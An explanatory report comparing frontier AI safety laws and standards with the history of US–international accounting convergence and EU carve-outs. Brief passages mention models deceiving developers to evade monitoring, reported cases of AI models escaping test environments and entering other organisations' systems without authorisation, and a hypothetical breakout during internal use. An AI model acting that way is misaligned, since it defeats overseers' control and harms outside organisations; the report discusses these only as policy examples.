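ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave out any of them if it justifies this in writing. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a process for managing risk, but little about how much risk it accepts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) also points out that AI risk management standards in general were written with the AI systems that preceded general-purpose models in mind, and are updated less often than companies' safety frameworks.

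China's framework is also general. The 2024 version recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities "have reached a certain threshold", but gave no figure. The 2025 version grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. TC260 has been far more exact about illegal and harmful content. Its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 90% on sampled answers. Inspectors can read an answer and decide whether it breaks China's content rules, but there is no agreed way to score how close a model is to helping someone build a weapon.

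On risk thresholds, the Illinois and California laws demand less than a principle would. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk and the safeguards it applies. The act sets no aim that those thresholds must meet, so a developer with lenient thresholds can comply as long as it publishes and follows them. The corresponding sentences of California's SB 53 are almost identical.

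New York started with a principle-based bill, passed by its legislature in June 2025, that barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Officials and courts would have decided what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

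Legislators dropped the ban and replaced much of the bill with California's wording, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes. They could have met the objection that the ban was vague by specifying which risks were unreasonable. Instead, the amendment removed the only requirement that let anyone other than the developer decide whether a model was safe enough. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the amended act, so the state's requirements may still become more specific.

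Illinois allows its attorney general to seek penalties from a developer that does not follow its own framework. This makes published promises more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise of four weeks of testing before every release. The annual audit doesn't remove this incentive because auditors will check companies against the companies' own standards, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains.

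The White House Accord borrows its structure from financial reporting. Mascellino lists four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Listed US companies have a similar arrangement for their accounts, but their auditors test whether the controls produce figures that follow US GAAP, a long published text. The accord's signers named risks to monitor, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and agreed that their models should not hack systems in unintended ways. They have no equivalent of US GAAP that sets how well the controls must work.

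### Exact deadlines beside undefined words

The same texts are much more rule-like about incident reports. The EU code gives signers 2 days to report that a model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. California usually allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California and Illinois also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

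Illinois's 72-hour reporting deadline is a rule, but a principle determines when it starts: when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. Suppose a security team sees unusual downloads on a Monday, and outside investigators confirm a theft that Friday. The report is due on Thursday if Monday's evidence was enough for a reasonable belief, and the following Monday if it wasn't.

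The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California and Illinois, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If thieves copy a frontier model and nobody has been hurt, a European signer must report the theft within five days, but a developer owes the two states no report. The thieves may have had the model for months before somebody is hurt and a report is due.

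The two states also count a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These definitions would probably exclude the best-known incidents of 2026. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of models reaching beyond their test environments.

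Illinois's definitions of who and what the law covers have two of the three features that SEC staff associated in 2003 with rules, bright lines and exceptions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If criminals used a model for thirty separate thefts of $100 million each, none would reach the $1 billion threshold, though together they would total $3 billion. The exceptions cover information already public in a similar form and the lawful activities of the federal government.

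The Illinois legislators anticipated one way around the computation threshold. A developer that buys an existing model and trains it further must add its own computation to that of the original training run. They did not mention a developer that trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so it is unclear whether the large model's computation counts toward the threshold.

Even the bright lines contain terms that need interpretation. The risk of 50 deaths must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the deaths. A developer could concede that every numerical threshold in the definition was met and still argue that its model's contribution was not material.

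The table sets the most specific clause in each text beside the least specific.

| Text | Issuer | Force in December 2026 | Most specific clause | Least specific clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | G7 governments | Voluntary | Publish a transparency report for each significant new release | Take "appropriate measures" against risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | ISO and IEC | Voluntary, with outside certification | Justify in writing the omission of any of 38 controls | Set criteria for acceptable risk |
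| Seoul commitments (2024) | UK and South Korean governments, with the signing companies | Voluntary | Publish a safety framework by the next AI summit | Set thresholds for "intolerable" risk |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter (2025) | European Commission | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Report incidents within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Decide whether risk is "acceptable" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | TC260, China | Guidance | Grade risks by use, intelligence and scale | Prevent loss of control |
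| SB 53 (2025) | California | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Describe the approach to catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act (amended 2026) | New York | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Report incidents within 72 hours | Describe the approach to catastrophic risk |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (2026) | Illinois | Binding from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Describe the approach to catastrophic risk |
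| White House Accord (2026) | US president and six companies | Voluntary | Have an independent board committee oversee the controls | Check that controls work as intended |

### Clauses that import outside standards

Legislators can leave the details to documents written by others. In California and Illinois, the first item a developer's framework must cover is its approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

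This clause names no standard and doesn't require a developer to follow one. A developer could describe its approach by writing that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and runs its tests using a published government method, or by writing that it studied the available standards and found them unsuitable for its models. But a developer that says it follows a standard must then do so, because the law requires it to comply with its own framework.

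The audit clause in Illinois relies more firmly on outside standards. Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". For company accounts this phrase has a settled meaning, because American professional and regulatory bodies publish detailed standards on topics such as independence and evidence. Those standards don't cover whether a test for bioweapons knowledge was hard enough or whether the testers tried seriously to draw out a model's abilities. Until somebody writes accepted standards for these questions, each auditor will have to use their own judgment, and two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

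An outside text can also replace a law's own requirements. Illinois officials may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and a developer that chooses to follow it is deemed to comply with the Illinois act to that extent. In Europe, developers may rely on the Code of Practice only until the standards bodies produce a harmonised standard, and those that follow the standard will then be presumed to comply.

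Importing a standard helps a law keep up with the technology, because the standard can change without a vote in the legislature. It also gives whoever writes the standard part of the lawmaking power. The SEC accepted this when it recognised the FASB's standards, but it kept the power to overrule the board. No official has a similar power over what counts as an "industry-consensus best practice" in California or Illinois. The leading developers could create a consensus by agreeing with each other.

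States can also arrive at a common text by copying one another. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants states to pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists the core elements as a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. OpenAI is one of the companies these laws regulate, so it has an interest in facing one set of requirements. The state laws already differ, however. Illinois copied California's list of framework topics nearly word for word but cut the usual reporting time from 15 days to three, and it is the only one of the three states to require audits.

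### The bodies writing the details

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation to turn international AI standards into criteria that an assessor can check. Its initial members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Siemens and Mastercard. Members write the specifications in working groups, according to Nemko Digital, which is also a member. One layer of specifications will contain requirements and guidance, and another will help assessors test against them.

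Appia wants companies to be able to reuse evidence. If a bank builds a loan adviser on another company's model, the bank would accept the supplier's evidence about the model and have only its own additions assessed. This works only if the criteria are specific enough for the bank to know what the supplier's evidence proves. Members that certify or insure AI systems also benefit from criteria they can check, much as auditors often prefer accounting rules. Appia's specifications are therefore likely to lean towards rules.

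It is less clear how much Appia will contribute on catastrophic risk. Craig Shank, its executive director, introduced it by talking about decisions on loans, schools and jobs. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives it a larger role, as a source of shared technical language that would let national and international institutions trust each other's work. OpenAI also describes a playbook under which outside evaluators should disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. That would make the reports more specific while leaving evaluators free to choose their tests.

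Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed reporting by The Information that the companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided.

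The companies' model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes detailed rules and can fine or expel firms, but it works under the SEC, which must approve most of its rules. According to the same report, the three companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but dropped the idea after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without that oversight, the authority would resemble a trade association whose members write their own obligations.

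The authority's standards could still acquire legal weight quickly. Illinois needs auditing standards for frontier AI by 2028, and the authority's standards could easily become the "generally accepted" ones if no others exist. California's clause on industry-consensus best practices would also lead developers to describe how they use the authority's standards. The companies that signed the White House Accord have separately agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

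The UK government's approach relies on expertise and persuasion. On 22 September 2026 the British prime minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and transparently. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, followed on 12 October with a plan to develop best practice with companies. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements, though the practices could later inform formal technical standards.

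The institute argues that recent progress has outpaced several existing practices and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The state laws are weakest at that stage. California and Illinois require a developer to publish its transparency report on a new model by the time it deploys the model, which may be long after staff have started using it internally. Illinois requires summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, but lets the developer propose "another reasonable schedule".

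In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice document on evaluating models, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

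*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) had proposed three groupings for this kind of work: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, including the United States; those countries plus China; and the whole world. The network is closest to the narrowest of these, and China is not a member.

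## How the United States and the international board tried to write the same standards

The institutes and company groups now drafting frontier AI standards answer to different authorities. Accounting's two main boards, the FASB in the United States and the international IASB, were in the same position in 2002, when they agreed to make their standards compatible. The FASB works under one regulator and one country's courts, while the IASB has to satisfy Europe, Australia and many other places.

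On joint projects, the boards met together, shared staff and tried to agree on one set of requirements, but each voted on its own text. If they disagreed, each could issue the version it preferred. This made it easier to abandon a negotiation, because neither board would be left without a standard.

### From model standards to a joint programme

Professional accountancy bodies from nine countries agreed in 1972 to create the International Accounting Standards Committee, which started work in 1973. They promised to use their best efforts to get its standards adopted at home. Twenty-eight years later, all nine countries still had their own standards, and only one allowed its domestic companies to use the international ones (Pacter, 2005, *What exactly is convergence?*).

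The committee began by listing about 25 areas in which accounting practice differed, including leases, pensions and research costs. It responded with broad principles and left out the detail most likely to clash with national standards. It often described several practices instead of choosing one. Small countries found these standards easy to adopt whole, but large countries almost always changed them. One Asian standard-setter claimed that its standards had complied with the international ones since 1972, and changed the date to 1978 when Pacter pointed out that the committee did not exist in 1972.

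The IASB replaced the committee in 2001 and aimed to produce a single set of global standards. In 2002 the European Union passed a regulation requiring listed companies to use IFRS from 2005, which gave the board a large group of users.

The United States chose convergence instead. In *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002), FASB and IASB pledged their best efforts to make their standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable" and to keep them compatible afterwards. Most people took "fully compatible" to mean that a company following US GAAP would also comply with IFRS, as Journal of Accountancy's *What have IASB and FASB convergence efforts achieved?* (2013) explains. The two sets of standards could still be worded differently. The boards also agreed that a change had to improve at least one set of standards, not just remove a difference.

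Convergence was easiest when one board copied the other. The IASB adopted the American approach to reporting business segments, a company's separate lines of business. Its standard on measuring fair value, the price an asset would sell for today, was virtually word-for-word the same as the FASB's, according to Pacter (2013).

On many topics neither board had a good standard for the other to adopt, so in a memorandum of February 2006 they decided to write new standards together instead of reconciling pairs of weak ones. The memorandum covered 11 areas. FASB and IASB's *Completing the February 2006 Memorandum of Understanding* (2008) gives 2011 as the target for finishing the standards on revenue and leases.

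### The switch that the SEC never scheduled

During these years it seemed possible that the United States would adopt IFRS outright. Until 2007, foreign companies listed in America that used other standards had to show what their profit and equity would have been under US GAAP. The SEC then dropped this requirement for companies using IFRS as the IASB issued it. The SEC's *Roadmap for the Potential Use of Financial Statements* (2008) set out seven milestones, including better standards and secure funding for the IASB. If the milestones were met, the SEC would decide in 2011 whether to require American companies to use IFRS from 2014.

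The SEC did not decide whether to bring IFRS into the American system. Its staff's final report, published in July 2012, made no recommendation on whether, how or when to do so, according to the law firm Cahill's *SEC Staff Publishes Final Report on Work Plan* (2012). The staff found that the vast majority of market participants opposed giving IFRS direct authority in the United States. Participants wanted an American body, probably the FASB, to endorse each standard and to influence the IASB through that role.

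Staff at the IFRS Foundation (2012) replied that most countries already used some form of endorsement. They warned that without an American decision on adoption, a decade of convergence might give way to "a new period of divergence". They also complained that they expected to collect only £1.3 million from the United States, when a contribution in proportion to the size of its economy would have been just over £4 million.

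By January 2013 the FASB was pursuing highly comparable standards instead of a single set. Its chair, Leslie Seidman, hoped the remaining differences would be like those between American English and the Queen's English, according to FM magazine's *New mechanisms eyed by FASB, IASB in long march toward global comparability* (2013). The change probably weakened the case for compromise. While American companies expected to switch to IFRS, each difference the boards removed would have made switching cheaper. Once they no longer expected to switch, the FASB had more reason to please the companies that would keep using its standards.

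Three large joint projects were still unfinished.

### Revenue

The boards were most successful with revenue recognition, which concerns when a company may count a sale. Neither wanted to defend its existing standards, because US GAAP contained more than a hundred separate revenue requirements, many of them for single industries, while the international standards gave little guidance on complicated contracts. In May 2014 the boards issued IFRS 15 and its American counterpart, Topic 606, with nearly identical requirements.

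Under both standards, a company lists the separate promises in a contract, divides the price among them, and counts each part as revenue when it keeps that promise. Suppose a phone company sells a handset with a year's service for $540. Sold separately, the handset would cost $200 and the service $400. The handset accounts for a third of the $600 total, so the company counts $180 as revenue when it hands over the handset and spreads the remaining $360 over the year.

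The two boards still used the word "probable" differently, each keeping the meaning its own companies were used to. Before it applies these steps, a company must judge it "probable" that the customer will pay. In IFRS this means more likely than not, while in US GAAP it means likely, which American accountants usually take as 75% or more. A contract with a customer who has a 60% chance of paying therefore passes the international test and fails the American one.

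### Leases

The lease project aimed to put leases on the balance sheet and end the practice of designing them to stay just under a percentage test. Both boards achieved this in 2016 for nearly all leases longer than a year, but they disagreed about how to report the cost.

Under IFRS 16, a company accounts for a lease as though it had borrowed money to buy the right to use the asset. It records depreciation on that right and interest on the debt, with the interest highest at the start. Under the FASB's Topic 842, a company does the same for leases that resemble a purchase. For other leases, it reports a single rental cost, spread evenly over the lease.

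If a company leases a machine for three years at $10,000 a year, paid at the end of each year, with interest at 5%, it starts with an asset and a debt of about $27,230 each under either standard. Under IFRS, the lease costs about $10,440 in the first year, $10,010 in the second and $9,550 in the third. Under US GAAP, it costs $10,000 every year if it counts as a rental. The total is $30,000 either way. Under IFRS, the company reports part of the cost as interest, so its first-year profit before interest is about $920 higher than under the US rental treatment.

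In 2010 the boards had jointly proposed the front-loaded pattern for all leases. Many companies objected, especially those renting property, because they paid a level rent and wanted a level cost. A compromise draft in 2013 pleased few people, and the following year each board settled on its own answer. American companies still have to sort their leases into two groups, and the FASB's guidance offers the old bright lines, 75% of the asset's life and 90% of its value, as one reasonable way to do it.

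### Credit losses, and one loan under both models

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks under both sets of standards generally recorded a loss on a loan only after something had gone wrong. Critics complained that banks recorded losses too late, and finance ministers and regulators urged the boards to write a joint replacement. The boards agreed on the principle that banks should record expected losses before they happen. They also drafted much of a common model, in which the amount a bank sets aside depends on how far a loan has deteriorated.

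In 2012 the FASB withdrew after American respondents doubted that companies could understand, apply and audit the model. The IASB kept it and issued IFRS 9 in 2014. The FASB issued its own standard, Topic 326, in 2016.

Under IFRS 9, a bank first sets aside an allowance for the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months. If the risk of default rises significantly after the bank makes the loan, the bank must allow for expected losses over the loan's remaining life. Under the American standard, the bank allows for expected lifetime losses from the first day.

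Suppose a bank lends a small business $10,000 for three years on the last day of the bank's financial year. The bank estimates a 2% chance of default in each year and expects to lose half the loan, $5,000, if the business defaults. This example adds the yearly chances together and ignores interest to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Date and risk of default | Allowance under IFRS 9 | Allowance under US GAAP |
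|---|---|---|
| Day of the loan, 2% a year for three years | $100 | $300 |
| One year later, still 2% a year | $100 | $200 |
| One year later, 3% a year, which the bank judges not to be a significant rise | $150 | $300 |
| One year later, 3% a year, which the bank judges to be a significant rise | $300 | $300 |
| One year later, 15% a year | $1,500 | $1,500 |

Every increase in the allowance reduces that year's profit. If the bank made $10 billion of such loans on that day, it would charge $100 million against profit under IFRS and $300 million under US GAAP. If every borrower repaid in full, both allowances would fall back to zero, so the models differ only in timing, which is what the boards had set out to fix.

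The IASB argued that the interest on a loan already pays the bank for taking the risk, so a bank that charges a fair rate should not report the loan's expected lifetime losses on the day it lends. The FASB requires banks to report them then, which avoids the sudden jump in the middle of the table, where two banks with the same borrower report $150 and $300 because they disagree about whether the borrower's risk has risen significantly. The IASB limited that disagreement by telling banks to presume a significant rise once a payment is 30 days late, unless they can show otherwise. The American standard needs no such test, but banks must forecast losses over the whole life of a loan, which could be 30 years for a mortgage. Both standards therefore leave banks a great deal of judgement.

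### Why revenue converged and loans did not

American officials often cite litigation as a reason for detailed standards. Seidman argued that the United States needs precise guidance because its culture is more litigious, and that its reporting system cannot run for long on broad principles alone, according to FM magazine's *Accounting standard-setters' union fragile amid US indecision on IFRS*. Litigation probably affected how much detail each standard contained. The IASB accepted more than 60 worked examples with IFRS 15, a lot by its standards. But litigation cannot be the main reason why some projects failed, because the same courts hear disputes about revenue, the subject of IFRS 15. Americans also disagreed about how much guidance they needed. In 2008 an advisory committee to the SEC had recommended removing guidance written for particular industries, which many companies wanted to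 keep.

Each project's starting point explains more of its outcome. Both boards wanted to replace their revenue standards, which dealt with a question most companies share. Leases and loans mattered most to particular groups, such as tenants and banks, who knew how much a change would cost them and lobbied their own board.

Companies' clearest reason to resist was LIFO, a method of valuing stock whose initials stand for "last in, first out". A shop that buys one lamp for $60 and later an identical one for $100, then sells one for $120, reports a profit of $20 under LIFO. If it assumed it had sold the older lamp, it would report $60. American tax law lets a company use LIFO to reduce its taxable profit only if it also uses LIFO in its published accounts. The IASB bans the method, so adopting IFRS in full would have raised some American companies' tax bills unless the tax rules changed too.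 IFRS Foundation staff pointed out that the dispute was about tax, not good reporting, and the SEC's staff agreed. But neither accounting board could change the tax law.

The crisis made a joint credit-loss standard more urgent, but it also put each board under pressure from its own politicians. In October 2008 the IASB, pressed by European governments, let banks move some assets out of market-value accounting without its usual consultation. The FASB loosened its guidance on market values in April 2009, weeks after members of Congress criticised its chair at a hearing.

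Ryan's *The Muddled State of Accounting Convergence* offers a simpler explanation: the SEC, the FASB and the IASB were all willing to compromise, but none would give up the right to decide. This fits the credit-loss project well, since the boards agreed on the aim but neither had to accept the other's view of how to meet it.

### Keeping converged texts the same

The two boards' versions of a converged standard start to diverge as soon as companies use it, because companies ask questions and each board has to answer them. For the revenue standard, the boards prepared for this by setting up a joint group to discuss questions from companies and auditors. Both boards then amended their texts, and FASB and IASB staff reported in June 2024 that many of the amendments were the same or similar.

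The IASB finished its review of IFRS 15 that September and concluded that the standard was working as intended. According to an IASB staff paper, many of the people the board consulted had asked it to keep at least the current degree of convergence with the US standard. That request makes both standards harder to improve, because they would diverge if either board fixed a flaw in its own text alone.

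Converged standards can diverge again when one board acts alone. The IASB had adopted the American approach to segment reporting for the sake of convergence, but the FASB has since required companies to disclose more about each segment's expenses, starting with their 2024 annual reports. The IASB had no similar project under way when the CFA Institute (2024), an association of investment professionals, compared the two sets of standards. The IASB in turn has written IFRS 18, which changes the layout of the income statement from 2027 and brings some company-defined performance figures into the audited accounts. The FASB has no equivalent. Andreas Barckow, then the IASB's chair, said that keeping standards converged is "oftentimes easier said than done".

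The CFA Institute dates the peak of convergence to the late 2010s and blames the split over credit losses for the decline that followed. It has campaigned for convergence for decades, so it has an interest in presenting the gap as a problem. It also counts leases as converged, while Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards* lists them among the topics on which the boards diverged. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the two lease standards produce mostly matching balance sheets but often different expenses.

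David Koo and two colleagues take a more relaxed view in George Mason University's *Does the world need a 'universal language' of accounting?* Koo reports that differences between the two sets of standards peaked before 2012, judging by comparisons published by two large audit firms. The share of companies outside North America using IFRS rose from 53.3% in 2011 to 76.7% in 2022, although the United States never joined. Koo thinks "managed divergence", in which two boards stay separate but learn from each other, may work better than a monopoly. The adoption figures stop before the newest one-sided standards took effect, so they don't contradict the CFA Institute's warning about the years since 2024.

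In December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said he had told the FASB's chair that it was "really important" to work with the IASB. Hohl wanted as much convergence as possible, partly because each board could learn from the comments the other had already collected. Three months earlier, according to Thomson Reuters, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had warned that the agency might reconsider its 2007 decision to drop the reconciliation if the IASB lacked full, stable funding.

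Both boards are changing leaders. Barckow's term ended on 30 June 2026, and the IFRS Foundation did not expect a permanent successor before October (Hood, 2026, *IASB will have new chair by October*). The FASB's parent body named Hillary Salo as the FASB's next chair in August (Umesh, 2026, *FAF picks Hillary H. Salo as next chair of FASB*). The FASB still cooperates with other national boards and held its 36th bilateral meeting with Japan's this summer.

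### Agreeing on AI safety principles first

The accounting boards agreed on their aims at one meeting in 2002 and then spent more than a decade working on the texts of the standards. Separate AI standard-setters should also expect to agree on principles more easily than on detailed requirements. Suppose a European and an American body agree that developers must test a model for dangerous capabilities before it can do serious harm. The European body then requires the tests before staff start using the model, and the American body requires them before public release. Both requirements follow the principle, but if the model breaks out of a test environment during internal use, only the European standard will have required testing beforehand. The accounting boards disagreed in the same way over when to record an expected loss.

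An agreement on principles would therefore be more useful if it also defined when a duty begins and what words such as "serious" and "significant" mean. Those choices are easier before companies have built their procedures around national texts. The first American state law is already in force and two more follow in January, so little time remains. Versions of an agreed text would also diverge faster than in accounting. The FASB took eight years after the crisis to issue a new credit-loss standard, while AI developers release new models every few months. Two AI bodies that agreed on a text would need a standing joint group, like the one for revenue, to answer questions and amend both versions together.

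They would also need a reason to keep compromising. Much of the accounting boards' reason came from the SEC, which rewarded their progress in 2007 by accepting foreign companies' IFRS accounts without a reconciliation. An AI regulator could offer something similar by accepting a developer's compliance with a foreign standard as long as that standard stayed equivalent to the domestic one. Illinois already lets its officials accept compliance with federal requirements in this way, but not with foreign ones.

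## How jurisdictions and companies adopt a standard with parts left out

Each government has to make IASB standards binding itself, and the IASB cannot force it to do so. *International Variations in IFRS Adoption and Practice* (Nobes, 2011) describes six ways countries have responded to IFRS. Israel requires listed companies to use whatever the IASB has currently issued. Canada puts each standard into its own law without changing the substance. Australia renumbers and lightly rewords the standards but intends its companies to comply with IFRS in full. Switzerland offers IFRS to listed companies as one of several choices. China takes IFRS as a starting point and makes changes. Venezuela also diverged from IFRS, but through neglect, because it adopted the whole set in 2004 and had not taken up all the later amendments by mid-2011.

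The sixth way is endorsement, which the European Union uses. The EU examines each new standard and amendment separately before making it law, and it can leave parts out.

Counts of countries that "use" IFRS usually ignore these differences. In *The continued survival of international differences under IFRS* (2013), Nobes examined the jurisdictions with the 16 largest stock markets and called the claim of very wide adoption "somewhere between an error and a misleading simplification".

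### How the EU endorses a standard

Endorsement starts with advice from the European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), a private body that the European Commission consults. EFRAG assesses whether the standard meets technical criteria such as relevance and comparability, is compatible with giving a true and fair view of a company, and would serve the European public good. Damiani reported that EFRAG recently applied these tests to IFRS 18, the new standard on the income statement, and recommended endorsement.

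The Commission then puts a proposal to the Accounting Regulatory Committee, where representatives of the member states vote by qualified majority. The European Parliament and the Council can object. According to the audit firm EY (2026), the process ends only when the EU publishes the text in its Official Journal. Nobes notes that this can take well over a year, so companies in the EU may miss the IASB's starting date.

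The European Commission may not rewrite a standard. Its *Explanatory Memorandum of the Commission Services on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2004) explains that the law was designed for accepting or rejecting standards whole. The Commission argued that it could still leave out a part if that part was "distinct and separable" and the rest remained workable. In questions and answers republished by Mondo Visione, it stressed that it had only removed provisions, not replaced or added any. But removing a prohibition, as the EU did in its first carve-out, has the same effect as adding a permission.

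### What the EU removed from IAS 39

More than 7,000 listed European companies were due to start using international accounting standards on 1 January 2005. The main obstacle was IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives. The European Commission objected to two parts of it.

One was the fair value option, which let a company choose to carry any financial asset or debt at its market value and report the changes as profit or loss. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors worried especially about companies valuing their own debts this way. If investors came to doubt that a bank would repay its €10 billion of bonds, and the bonds' market value fell to €9.5 billion, the bank could report the €500 million drop as a gain.

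The other part limited hedge accounting, which lets a company report gains and losses on a hedge together with those on the item it is hedging. Many European banks hold deposits that customers may withdraw at any time but mostly leave alone for years. Suppose a bank pays a low, stable rate on €1 billion of these core deposits, lends the money at a floating rate, and uses an interest-rate swap to steady its income. When rates rise, the swap loses €20 million, and the low-rate deposits become worth about €20 million more to the bank. IAS 39 made the bank report the loss on the swap but did not allow hedge accounting for a portfolio of core deposits, so the bank could not report the offsetting gain.

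The Commission let the member states choose between leaving out the disputed provisions, exempting banks from the standard, and delaying the whole standard. Only a few states supported exempting banks. The Commission argued that a delay would cause confusion and reward companies that had prepared late. On 1 October 2004 the committee voted for the two carve-outs, and on 19 November the Commission adopted IAS 39 without the disputed provisions.

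A member state could require its companies to follow the original hedging provisions of IAS 39, and a company could follow them voluntarily if its state did not, according to IAS Plus' *ARC endorses IAS 39 with two parts modified* (2004). Neither could restore the full fair value option, because European company law already restricted valuing debts at market prices.

The EU ended one of its two carve-outs in November 2005, when it restored the fair value option that the IASB had narrowed that June. Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner in charge, said then in a European Commission statement that the carve-outs "were always intended to be exceptional and temporary". Yet the hedging carve-out was still in place in January 2026, according to EY, more than 21 years after the vote. It remains even though IFRS 9 has replaced most of IAS 39, because IFRS 9 lets companies continue to use the old hedging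 provisions. Agence Europe's *EFRAG launches consultation on amendments to IFRS standards* (2026) reported that EFRAG began consulting in February 2026 on an IASB proposal for a new way to account for the kind of risk these hedges cover, and that banks in the EU were still using their own adaptation.

### The amendment of October 2008

Four years after that vote, the threat of another carve-out led the IASB to change the standard. IAS 39 barred banks from moving assets out of the "trading" category, where every fall in market price reduced profit. During the financial crisis prices were collapsing, and US standards already allowed such transfers in rare circumstances. The French government publicly demanded the same option, Nobes writes, and European officials made clear they would carve out the ban if the IASB kept it.

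The IASB's trustees allowed it to skip consultation, and on 13 October 2008 it permitted transfers in "rare circumstances". The EU endorsed the amendment two days later. Banks could backdate a transfer to 1 July. If a bond was worth €100 million on 1 July and €80 million at the end of September, a bank could move it in October and keep the €20 million fall out of its third-quarter profit, as long as it still expected to be repaid. Deutsche Bank avoided write-downs of more than €800 million in that quarter and reported a profit before tax when it would otherwise have reported a loss.

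The IASB kept a single text by loosening the standard everywhere, including in countries that had not asked for the change, whereas a European carve-out would have loosened it only in Europe.

### Yearly groups of insurance contracts

IFRS 17, the standard on insurance contracts, took effect in 2023. It requires insurers to divide their contracts into groups and forbids them to put contracts issued more than one year apart in the same group. Without the yearly limit, expected profit on older contracts could keep losses on newer ones from being reported. Suppose an insurer expects €50 million of future profit on its 2023 contracts and €10 million on its 2024 contracts, then cuts each estimate by €20 million. With separate groups, it immediately reports a loss of €10 million on the 2024 contracts. With a single group, it reports no loss, because the €60 million of expected profit exceeds the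 €40 million cut.

Insurers in several European countries objected because they sell policies that share investment returns between generations of customers, so profit does not really belong to any one year's contracts. The IASB considered an exemption but decided against it in 2020, and EFRAG's members were split. In November 2021 the EU endorsed the standard but let insurers ignore the yearly limit for these policies and for some others in which they match assets closely to future payments. Insurers that use this exemption must disclose it, and the Commission must review it by the end of 2027.

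The Commission went further than in 2004. It kept the provision in the text but made it optional, which is harder to describe as merely removing part of the standard.

### Japan, India and China

Japan issued its Modified International Standards in 2015. They follow IFRS apart from two changes. The more important one concerns goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired business exceeds the value of its identifiable net assets. IFRS bans companies from spreading the cost of goodwill over time and requires them to test it each year for a loss in value. The Japanese version requires companies to spread the cost over up to 20 years. Spreading ¥10 billion of goodwill over 20 years reduces profit by ¥500 million a year, while under IFRS there would be no charge unless the acquisition went badly. The other change makes companies eventually include in profit certain gains and losses that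 IFRS permanently excludes.

Years after the modified standards were released, no listed company had used them. Japanese companies could already choose between Japanese standards, which also spread the cost of goodwill over time, and unmodified IFRS, which foreign investors recognise, so the modified version offered them little more.

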